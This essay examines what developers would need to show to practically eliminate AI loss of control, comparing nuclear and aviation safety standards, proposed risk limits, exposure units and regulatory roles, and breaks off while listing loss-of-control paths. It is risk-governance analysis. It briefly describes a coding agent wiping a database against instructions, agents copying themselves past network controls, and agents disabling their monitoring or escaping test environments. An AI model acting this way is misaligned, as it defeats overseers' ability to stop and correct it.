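# What practically eliminating AI loss of control would require of developers

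## What the nuclear and aviation standards demand

Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition follows the International AI Safety Report, though others exist. Experts disagree about how likely this outcome is.

Nuclear and aviation regulators have worked for decades on the related problem of what engineers must show before they may build a machine whose worst failure nobody would accept even once. Nuclear regulators require designers to "practically eliminate" certain accidents, and aviation regulators require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". In the regulators' texts, both phrases mean much more than "very rare", and most of the extra meaning concerns the kind of evidence a designer must provide.

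### Practical elimination in nuclear power

In nuclear safety, "practically eliminate" is a term used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. The agency's safety standards do not bind states by themselves, but many states write them into their national rules. In its 2016 design requirements, the agency required designers to practically eliminate the possibility of an "early" or a "large" radioactive release. The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a safety guide of January 2024 numbered SSG-88, explains how designers can show that they have done this.

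The 2016 international requirements define early and large releases by how well people outside the plant could be protected. A release is early if people nearby would need protection that is unlikely to be fully effective in time. It is large if protective measures limited in duration and area would not be enough. Neither definition specifies a quantity of radioactivity, and states have handled this in different ways. Some work out for each site how quickly the authorities could act, some look for releases far above what they would tolerate from a core melt, and some set release limits together with target frequencies.

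Practical elimination builds on an older idea called defence in depth, which arranges successive barriers so that the failure of one does not weaken the next. A barrier here is any technical or organisational provision that can stop an accident before it leads to the outcome to be prevented. Nuclear designers distinguish five levels of defence.

1. Sound design and construction keep the plant in normal operation.
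2. Control and protection systems catch deviations and bring the plant back.
3. Safety systems handle the accidents that the designers planned for, each typically expected less than once in a hundred reactor-years.
4. Further equipment copes with a melting core and keeps the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, intact.
5. Emergency teams on and off the site limit the harm from a release.

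States differ on whether multiple failures that stop short of melting the core belong to the third level or the fourth. Each level should be reliable enough to bring the plant under control without help from the next, and the IAEA warns designers against weakening one level because the others look strong. It also concedes that full independence is hard to achieve. Two levels may share a component or a power supply. A common-cause failure, in which several barriers fail for the same reason, may start with an unnoticed design error or a maintenance mistake. Designers have to look for such dependencies, remove them as far as is reasonably practicable, and justify any that remain.

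Practical elimination is for accidents that would defeat this whole arrangement. It applies only to event sequences (chains of failures or actions leading from a starting event to the outcome) whose consequences would be unacceptable and which no reasonably practicable means could mitigate. The clearest example is a sudden rupture of the reactor vessel. Levels two to four would be of no use, because the rupture would leave nothing to hold the core and its cooling water, and a pressure wave or flying debris could damage the containment at the same moment.

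The demonstration begins with a list, which designers compile from both ends. Working top-down, they start from phenomena that could breach the containment, such as a hydrogen explosion, and ask what could produce them. Working bottom-up, they go through every sequence that could end in a severe accident and ask what it would do to the containment. They have to cover every operating mode, including refuelling with the containment open, and every building that stores fuel. Then they group the results into a manageable number of bounding cases. The IAEA suggests five families:

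- prompt core damage that quickly takes the containment with it;
- early containment failure by other means, such as a steam explosion;
- late containment failure;
- sequences that bypass the containment altogether;
- serious damage to fuel in the storage pool.

The designer may not remove an item from the list merely because it looks unlikely. For each group, the designer identifies the safety provisions, argues case by case that they are sufficient, and records the argument in the plant's safety analysis report.

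The IAEA permits two forms of argument. Preferably, the designer shows that the sequence is physically impossible. The designer may instead show, "with a high level of confidence", that the sequence is extremely unlikely to arise, but only if showing impossibility is not achievable.

An accident sequence counts as physically impossible only if the laws of nature rule it out, and the argument for this cannot rely on active components or operator actions. Few cases qualify. One is a runaway power surge in a light water reactor whose core has the right nuclear characteristics, because the core's own physics pushes the power back down under every combination of power, pressure and temperature. Another is molten fuel bursting out under high pressure in a pressurised heavy water reactor. The pressure tubes in that design fail rapidly once the fuel overheats, so the system loses its pressure before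 much of the core can melt. Engineers understand the physics in both cases.

Designers have to take the second route for most sequences, but the guide puts no number on either "extremely unlikely" or "a high level of confidence". Regulators and designers may set target frequencies; for new plants, the goal is typically less than one core damage event per 100,000 reactor-years. But the IAEA is firm that meeting a target does not excuse designers from further engineering analysis or from adding protection that is reasonably practicable. The calculation depends on models of severe accidents, and researchers only partly understand some of the phenomena in those models. So even where the calculated chance of core damage is very low, designers must assume that the core melts and design the containment to withstand it.

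The argument rests instead on engineering. The designer has to show that the provisions are adequate, robust under the conditions they would face, and independent of each other. Computer models must be validated for the use at hand. When there is too little experimental data to quantify the uncertainty, analysts vary the assumptions and check that the conclusion still holds. Operators should have few essential actions to perform, and any claim that they will perform them reliably needs a human-factors assessment. If there is a target frequency, the combined frequency of all the listed sequences must meet it, so a designer cannot pass by dividing one large risk into many small ones.

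A reactor vessel has no second barrier, so the whole safety case rests on the first level of defence. Engineers choose suitable materials, make the vessel as free of defects as they can, and ensure it can tolerate any that remain. They have to know how defects grow, monitor continuously for leaks, and inspect the vessel throughout its life. Long-established technical standards govern all of this. A probabilistic calculation may supplement the case. It can draw on measured properties such as the toughness of the metal and the stresses in the welds, so it does not require a statistical record of burst vessels.

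Steam explosions can occur when molten core material falls into water. Despite decades of research, the IAEA still holds that nobody can fully eliminate the risk in every such scenario. It prefers to keep the melt out of the water. If a design lets the core drop into a pool, the designer must prove from the physics of that scenario that an explosion could not break the containment.

The guide mainly addresses new, land-based plants with water-cooled reactors. The IAEA cautions that some recommendations might not apply to other coolants or innovative designs, or might need judgement. Owners of older plants compare their plants with the current standard at periodic reviews and improve what they reasonably can. Many of those plants have protective features for the sequences in question, even though no one has carried out the formal demonstration.

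The other limit is that "practically eliminated" does not mean emergency planning can stop. Regulators still require the authorities around a new plant to prepare for a release that its designer claims to have practically eliminated.

### Extremely improbable failures in aviation

In aviation, the core requirement is law. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in force since 26 September 2024, revised the standards for transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners. Section 25.1309 requires that each catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and, separately, that it not result from a single failure. European rules are very similar because the FAA aligned its text with theirs as far as it could.

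A companion circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply. It has no legal force, and a manufacturer may propose another method. The analysis covers equipment failures, human errors and outside events such as lightning or bird strikes, but not sabotage.

Manufacturers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they consider what would happen if each function of the airplane and its systems were lost or went wrong. They then sort the resulting failure conditions into five classes by severity. Conditions with no effect on safety carry no requirement. In the other four classes, the worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be.

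| Severity | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | "Probable": once or more in the life of each airplane | Order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | "Remote": several times across many airplanes of the type | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
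| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | "Extremely remote": a few times across all airplanes of the type | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | "Extremely improbable": never expected in the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The legal definition is the verbal one. The numbers are aids to engineering judgement, and "on the order of" allows the FAA to accept a result up to three times the nominal limit for a catastrophic condition. To get the average probability, analysts divide the number of times they predict the condition will occur over the lives of all airplanes of the type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. One in a billion per flight hour corresponds to an average of one occurrence in about 114,000 years of continuous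 flight by a single airplane.

Engineers reach such figures by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can go undetected for many flights. In the FAA's example, the hidden failure is present with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the second failure occurs once in a million flight hours, so the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion per flight hour. If the second failure is ten times as frequent, the hidden one has to be ten times as rare, at 1 in 10,000, to reach the same figure.

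The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If a shared cause, such as a contaminated fluid, produces both failures and arises once in ten million hours, the catastrophe happens at least that often. That is a hundred times the limit, however low the calculated product is.

The single-failure rule has a wide reach because the FAA counts as one failure any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. Three flight computers with the same undiscovered software error therefore count as one computer with respect to that error. The designer must assume that any single element, component or connection will fail on any given flight, even if it is expected to fail only once in a trillion hours, and must show that the airplane would survive.

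As a narrow exception, manufacturers may set aside a failure mode if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude without reservation that it would not happen, but they may not use probabilities to argue this. The FAA also allows some latitude where a failure would be catastrophic only in operating or weather conditions that are themselves extremely remote. Separate rules cover the airplane's basic structure and some hazards, such as an engine rotor bursting through its casing. Nuclear regulators let a designer rely on a single component without a backup, such as the reactor vessel, if its pedigree is good enough. The presumption for aircraft systems is against such reliance, so the reactor vessel would fit awkwardly under the aviation rules.

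Calculation alone will generally not satisfy the FAA either. Data on component failures are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, so analysts have to err on the safe side and justify their assumptions, data sources and techniques. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability of one in a billion does not make the design acceptable. The agency does not think it is currently feasible to assign probabilities to flight crew errors, so manufacturers instead have to verify that the crew would notice the problem and could reasonably be expected to deal with it in time. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers add development assurance, which means planned checks on the requirements, the design and its implementation.

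The standards do not exempt new technology. If a manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption, it can make the analysis or the design more conservative, or show that the conclusion holds across the whole range of uncertainty. Data from service may later justify relaxing some of that conservatism, for example by lengthening the interval between checks.

### Where one in a billion comes from

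The figure goes back to Concorde. According to the historical appendix to the FAA circular, the British aviation authority of the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. The combined rate of all system-related catastrophes should therefore stay below one per ten million flight hours.

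The Concorde standard stopped at that total. It gave no number for an individual catastrophic condition, because its authors held that no single failure should foreseeably cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. But adding up every hazard on an airplane turned out to be onerous and somewhat impractical. In its later general requirements the authority assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share of the total:

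(10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour × 0.1 due to systems) ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

The FAA took over the approach in 1982 and has kept the values ever since.

The three inputs are a rounded accident rate, a rough estimate, and an assumption that the British authority made to save work. An airplane with a thousand catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would suffer a system-related catastrophe once in a million hours, as often as the authority expected severe accidents from all causes combined.

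The division by a hundred has another consequence. Imagine a type whose airplanes fly 100 million hours between them. One condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.1 times in all that flying, which fits the definition of extremely improbable well enough. A hundred such conditions would be expected to produce ten catastrophes. The promise that an event will never occur in the life of the fleet thus attaches to each failure condition taken alone, and need not hold for the lot of them. (Nuclear analysts who work to a target frequency have to keep the sum below it.)

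The FAA acknowledges that its numerical values are not accident-rate goals and that they apply only to hazards engineers can control statistically, which excludes single failures. It defends the values on the grounds that airplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That record reflects fail-safe design and engineering judgement as well as numerical targets, so it offers little support for using the numbers alone.

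### What the two standards have in common

The standards differ on whether risks must be added up and on how far a designer may trust one component, but the demonstration needs much the same inputs in both. The usual objection to applying either to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them) is that most of these inputs are missing. The last column of the table gives the objection for each row. It is weakest in the first row, because the international nuclear text has no numerical threshold either, and in the last, because any developer willing to accept the drawbacks of caution can be cautious.

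| What the designer needs | Nuclear | Aviation | Is frontier AI said to lack it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded outcome | A release that off-site protection cannot handle | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Partly: the definition describes an end state but gives no measurable threshold |
| Listed paths | A search from both ends, grouped into bounding cases | A hazard assessment of every function | Yes |
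| Independent barriers | Five levels, as independent as practicable | No catastrophe from a single failure or a shared cause | Yes |
| Validated models | Models validated for the intended use | Justified assumptions, data and techniques | Yes |
| Relevant experience | Records of operation and accidents, and experiments | Service history of similar systems | Yes |
| Conservative treatment of uncertainty | Safety margins and sensitivity analyses | Extra conservatism where validation data are missing | No, although it is hard to know how much caution is enough without the four rows above |

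## Setting the criterion for AI

Nobody appears to have proposed practical elimination by name as the criterion AI developers must show they meet. People who want to apply nuclear or aviation standards to AI have proposed numerical limits, or have asked for a number without supplying one. Numerical limits are an odd part of those standards to borrow, because the IAEA puts no number on "extremely unlikely" and the FAA treats its numbers as aids to judgement.

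*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a frontier system is safe, comes closest to the nuclear idea. It says developers should eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the risk from the rest. Safety engineers in most industries already work in that order, but practical elimination demands more. A designer must either show that an accident is impossible or have high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. An estimate below a numerical limit is not enough, because an estimate can meet the limit even if nobody has much confidence in it.

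### The proposed limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss numerical limits in the most detail. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. They cite aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour as an example but recommend no figure for AI. AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set these capability thresholds, and only as one consideration among several, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

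They found that regulators set acceptable levels of risk by looking at risks that people already accept, such as driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most copy other industries, but this gives little guidance because standards vary so widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Few regulators have tried a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators did, by working out how much benefit aviation delivers for each death it risks and applying the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would work badly for AI if much of its value lay in scientific advances that no company gets paid for.

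*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for "widespread loss of control". It proposes that developers of high-risk AI make a positive case that they are keeping risks below limits set by a regulator, as operators in other dangerous industries must. The paper calls all its figures illustrative and does not derive this one. It gives the same limit for AI-enabled hacking that creates a major national security risk, even though its description of loss of control includes human extinction. It also does not say whether the 1 in 100,000 applies to a year, a model or a company.

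Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his limit on the risk accepted for nuclear power. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if society accepts a one in ten million annual chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Extinction is clearly worse than a meltdown, but his argument includes no reason why the limit should be ten or a hundred times stricter rather than, say, a million times.

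Russell's starting point is uncertain too. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) also reports him using one in ten million, as a requirement on European plants, but the columnist Tanit Koch gives his figure for a meltdown as one in a million. Both figures are stricter than the IAEA's typical goal for new plants of one core damage event per 100,000 reactor-years. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show less than one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years and less than one large release per million. Applying Russell's factor of 10 to 100 to the IAEA's goal would give a limit for extinction between one in a million and one in ten million.

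He compares his limit with the probabilities of catastrophe that heads of AI companies have stated, which range from 10% to 25%. In one interview he called AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, and in New Delhi he said the industry was off by a factor of 10 to 50 million. The comparison is loose because his limit is annual and the executives' estimates cover no particular period. The gap is wide enough that this hardly affects his conclusion, but a regulator drafting a rule would need a more precise comparison.

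Some people take their criterion from the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the probability of this was above 3 in 1,000,000, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. The post was written by a former ExxonMobil engineer and published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. The engineer compares Compton's limit with risks that industries accept today. A well-run refinery tolerates, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a single death from any one source, and NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission.

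The engineer doubts that AI could ever meet Compton's figure. In the post, the engineer starts from a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, that leaves a risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, still about 17 to 170 times Compton's figure.

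Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the same episode to argue that companies building all-powerful AI should calculate the probability that it escapes human control. He and three students call this probability the "Compton constant", the Guardian reported in May 2025 in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. According to PC Gamer, his own calculations put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90%, and he hopes that a method shared between companies would create political pressure to act on the results. But a company that has calculated the constant still needs a limit to compare it with, and the history does not provide a firm one. The MIRI post describes a limit that Compton chose beforehand, whereas in the Guardian's account he approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three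 million, about a ninth of the figure in the post.

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) summarise a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They recommend sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, using numbers where possible and written scenarios elsewhere, but propose no limit. They think the severity of loss of control is hard to estimate because possible outcomes vary so much.

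That difficulty need not prevent anyone from setting a limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a tolerance ideally be expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. When severity is hard to measure, it recommends describing the harmful outcome in words and quantifying only its probability. Nuclear and aviation regulators define unacceptable outcomes in much the same way.

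A usable description of loss of control may be possible, at least for AI that a developer runs inside its own company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines it in that setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. The nuclear definition of an early release similarly depends on whether people could act in time. A regulator would still have to define serious harm and would need different wording for systems outside the company.

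| Proposal | Limit | Counted against | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | No figure | 12 months, as a possibility | Ultimately regulators |
| Wasil and colleagues | 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control, as an illustration | Not stated | Regulators |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion for extinction | A year, by analogy with a meltdown | Governments |
| MIRI post | 3 in 1,000,000 for extinction, as a yardstick | Not stated | Not stated |
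| Tegmark | No figure | Not stated | Not stated; companies calculate the risk |
| Caputo and colleagues | No figure | Not stated | Governments, with public deliberation |
| Campos and colleagues | No figure for loss of control | A unit of time, such as a year | Regulators; developers until then |

### What developers say they will tolerate

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria. None of the frameworks stated a risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or explained how the company had decided how much risk to take.

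Several companies had defined the harm but not its acceptable probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. xAI set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage for misuse, but set none for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly left out misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, because it considered its capability levels for that risk exploratory and illustrative. Misalignment is one of the main ways people expect loss of control to happen. Cohere excluded autonomy and self-replication from its framework, citing the immaturity of the research.

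The assessors work at SaferAI, whose researchers also wrote much of the standard they applied, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. The percentage scores, which ranged from 8% to 34%, are therefore open to question. The finding about tolerances depends much less on the scoring, since anyone can check whether a document contains a probability. However, that finding dates from December 2025, and companies often revise these documents. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

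Failing to state a risk tolerance has legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, but a developer is unlikely to be penalized for exceeding a tolerance it never stated. Applying a tolerance also requires an estimate of the risk remaining after safeguards, and the engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major laboratory that had published anything like a concrete estimate.

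### Agent-hours and years

A probability means little without an exposure unit, the unit of operation it is counted against. Aviation uses the flight hour, and nuclear power uses the reactor-year. The obvious equivalent for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) is the agent-hour, or one agent running for one hour.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If that number ran all year, they would accumulate

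30,000 agents × 8,760 hours ≈ 263 million agent-hours a year

Suppose a regulator copied the aviation figure and allowed one loss of control per billion agent-hours:

263 million × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.26 events a year

So the limit would permit one loss of control roughly every four years on a single platform at a single company. Now suppose that the regulator wanted no more than a one in a million chance per year from the same platform:

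10⁻⁶ ÷ 263 million ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per agent-hour

This is about 260,000 times stricter than the aviation figure. The choice of unit matters even more for the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest. It would permit one event in 100,000 years if it applied annually to the whole platform, but about 2,600 events every year if it applied to each agent-hour.

Most of the reasons for measuring aviation safety by flight hours don't apply to AI. When an airplane crashes, the rest of the fleet can keep flying and investigators can find the cause, so a rate of crashes per hour is meaningful. After a loss of control, as defined here, a society has no clear way to recover, and it might not get the chance to observe a rate. Agents running on the same model also share its flaws, so a thousand of them working for an hour may repeat one test a thousand times, and they may all fail together.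 Some agent-hours are also more dangerous than others. An agent summarising documents has fewer ways to cause trouble than one with permission to change the company's security software.

A limit on the risk from each training run would cover dangers that arise while a developer is making a model and has not yet deployed any agents. But it would let the total risk grow with the number of runs, and it would not cover dangers that arise after training.

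An annual limit for a developer's whole operation avoids these problems. The developer can still calculate in agent-hours if it lowers the hourly limit as it adds agents. With 300,000 agents instead of 30,000, the same annual limit of one in a million would require an hourly limit of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ per agent. The FAA doesn't adjust its limit per flight hour when airlines fly more, so the number of failures it permits rises with traffic.

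Annual limits also have drawbacks. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit the business cycle, but note that this would exclude harms that take longer to develop. A regulator could include those harms by counting them in the year control is lost. Small annual risks also add up. A risk of 1 in a million a year becomes about 1 in 20,000 over fifty years, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable too.

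### One limit for all paths together

The aviation limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. If a regulator applied the same rule to Anthropic's 30,000 agents, and a hundred paths to loss of control were each exactly at the limit, the rule would permit about 26 loss-of-control events a year.

A limit on each path also rewards a developer for dividing the paths more finely. "An agent copies itself to an outside server" could become ten paths, one for each way of getting past the network controls, each with its own allowance. A single limit on the total across all paths, as in nuclear power, removes this incentive.

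American regulators of rocket launches have used both methods. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast, a total of 90 in a million, and later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The regulators made the change to simplify licensing, but the new rule also lets an operator accept a little more risk from debris if it reduces the risk from blast by as much.

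The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Adding the probabilities of the listed paths to loss of control therefore gives a safe upper bound on their combined risk, even when two paths share a cause, as long as the separate probabilities are right. Multiplying probabilities, by contrast, requires independence. The sum leaves out any path that the developer has failed to list, so a careful regulator would reserve part of the permitted total for those.

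The total also has to cover all developers. Caputo and colleagues point out that most discussion of risk management concerns individual developers, while society accepts the risk from all of them together. Ten developers that each stay just below one in a million a year impose a combined risk of nearly one in 100,000 a year. A regulator would therefore have to set the total first and then divide it among developers. When a new developer enters, either the existing ones give up part of their allowance or the total rises.

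### Who should set the limit

Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to show that they meet it. In AI, the companies mostly define the level themselves and also show that they meet it. Nearly everyone who has proposed applying the other industries' standards to AI wants to change this. Russell told NDTV in February 2026 that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (September 2026), he compared this with airplanes, which nobody may sell until they meet the safety requirements.

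The main argument is that a developer gets much of the benefit of going ahead, while most of the people it puts at risk have no say. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists regulators, users and developers among those who should decide how much risk to tolerate. Loss of control could also harm people who have never used an AI system, and only a public authority could plausibly act for them. Competition also gives developers a reason to be lenient with themselves, and Caputo and colleagues expect this pressure to be strongest for the most capable systems, which also carry the most risk.

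Regulators would have trouble doing the job, though. The information they need is split between developers, who know what their systems can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about hostile groups and weak points in society. A new regulator would also have to build up the expertise to check a company's estimate. A national regulator has authority only over developers in its own jurisdiction, while the harm could occur anywhere.

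These are reasons for regulators to demand information from developers and to cooperate across borders, but they do not make developers suitable judges of how much risk other people should bear. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues propose that each developer state its own risk tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. That would at least let outsiders see the choice and object to it.

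The public's part is harder to specify. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept a one in ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor. That seems right, and it is enough to reject the probabilities that some company heads have stated. But few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion, so a regulator would learn very little from a survey that asked them to choose. Public deliberation is probably more useful on the questions behind the number, such as whether any expected benefit could justify a risk to everyone and how cautious to be when experts disagree.

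### The objection of false precision

Many people who work on AI risk are wary of quantifying it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* counts loss of control among the frontier risks that are hardest to analyse concretely. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds but give several reasons why risk estimates are poor. Few incidents have occurred, so analysts have to rely on models and expert judgement. The models are underdeveloped, researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail, and the most important path to harm may be one nobody has thought of. On this view, a limit of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per agent-hour is false precision, because no one could tell whether a system met it.

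An unreliable risk estimate might also be worse than none. A company under pressure to release a model can choose assumptions that bring its estimate below the limit, and the result will look more scientific than an admission that the risk is unknown.

The usual reply is that a developer that refuses to state a number for the risk it will tolerate has still chosen one. Campos and colleagues argue that developers define their tolerance implicitly when they choose their safeguards, in a way that most outsiders cannot interpret. A company that releases a model has accepted whatever risk remains, whether that is one in a hundred or one in a billion. If it has not committed to a limit in advance, it can decide afterwards that the risk it found was acceptable.

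The objection also fails to separate a limit from an estimate. A limit is a decision about how much risk to accept, and a regulator can make it without data on how often AI systems escape control. Estimating a system's risk does require that data. If the estimate is too uncertain for anyone to show that the system meets the limit, the developer hasn't shown it either, and it is better for everyone to know this.

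So the reply is a good answer to people who would set no limit, but it doesn't make the estimates trustworthy. To address that, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require companies to bring in outside assessors. Companies could also give each step of a path to a different assessor, which would make it harder for any one assessor to manipulate the total. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety margin that grows with the measurement error. If analysts think their estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, for example, a system would need an estimated risk of one in 100 million to satisfy a limit of one in a million. The margin helps only if the analysts are right about the size of their error, and they may be wrong about it for loss of control.

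A regulator could instead follow the IAEA and require high confidence that loss of control is extremely unlikely, without defining either phrase in numbers. This works tolerably well in nuclear power because regulators and engineers have spent decades deciding what the words mean in particular cases, and because states can add their own target frequencies. AI has no such body of decisions, so a developer left to interpret "extremely unlikely" alone could make it mean almost anything. For now, regulators probably need to add a number to the verbal standard, even if they expect to revise it.

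## Listing the paths to loss of control and estimating their likelihood

A developer with a limit to meet has to find every sequence of events that could breach it. Nuclear designers compile their list by working both from the top down and from the bottom up. Under the IAEA's single test, a sequence belongs on the list if it could end with the plant failing to confine its radioactive material.

The nearest AI equivalent of confinement is people's ability to stop an AI system and reverse what it is doing. A sequence of events belongs on the list if it could end with nobody able to do that. The main definitions of loss of control differ on how bad a situation must be to count, so the list depends on which definition the developer uses.

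### Which outcome to eliminate

Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, an incident is a loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining control. The definition in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions using an incident in which a coding agent wiped a whole production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. The incident meets the Code's definition because the users could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not meet the Report's because they easily regained control.

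To practically eliminate loss of control in the Code's sense, a developer would therefore have to prevent every serious act of disobedience, and this incident alone would mean that the industry has failed. (The Code only requires developers to assess and mitigate the risk.) In the Report's sense, the developer would have to ensure that people can always stop the agent and recover. Wiped databases would still matter as precursors, which are less serious events that share part of the path to loss of control.

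Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They set the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

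| Event | EU Code of Practice | International AI Safety Report | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent wipes a database against instructions | Covered | Not covered | Deviation |
| An AI system causes $50 billion of damage before engineers manage to stop it weeks later | Covered | Unclear | Bounded |
| AI systems cause human extinction | Covered | Covered | Strict |

The grades help with the middle row, because the Report leaves open whether a very difficult and costly recovery still counts as a "clear path". But they would make a poor criterion for elimination. The Apollo team found 40 loss of control scenarios in the 130 works it reviewed, and could estimate the cost of only 12. It wanted to rate each scenario on both severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but used the same cost estimate for both.

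Persistence matters most here. Suppose an agent spreads copies of itself that nobody can remove, and the copies have so far done $10 million of damage. This is a deviation if classified by cost, but it is a loss of control under the Report's definition, and a developer should want to rule it out because nobody can predict what the copies will do next. The Apollo team also left out scenarios of human disempowerment, which it considered too uncertain, although a world in which people survive but AI systems make the decisions may fit the Report's definition better than extinction does.

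The Report's definition is therefore the better starting point, but a regulator would have to specify who must be able to regain control and how quickly.

### A draft of the list

Developers have few examples to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, which is probably easier than listing the paths to loss of control.

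Working from the top down, a developer would ask what could prevent people from stopping an AI system. The system might run on computers they cannot reach, act faster than they can respond, or conceal what it is doing. People might also come to depend on it so much that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on.

Working from the bottom up, the developer would list possible starting events. Training might give a model goals that nobody intended. Someone might forget to revoke a permission, or a thief might steal a password. The list would also include ordinary malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues argue could trigger a loss of control even if researchers had solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals.

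The results might then form five groups like the IAEA's. The grouping below is only an illustration and comes from no regulator or developer.

| Group | Nuclear counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss during training | Prompt core damage that takes the containment with it | A training run produces a far more capable model, which breaks out of its test environment before anyone has assessed it |
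| Fast loss during internal use | Early containment failure | Agents with access to the developer's infrastructure disable their monitoring and act faster than staff can respond |
| Gradual loss during internal use | Late containment failure | Agents write more and more of the code, tests and monitoring tools, until staff can neither check the work nor manage without it |
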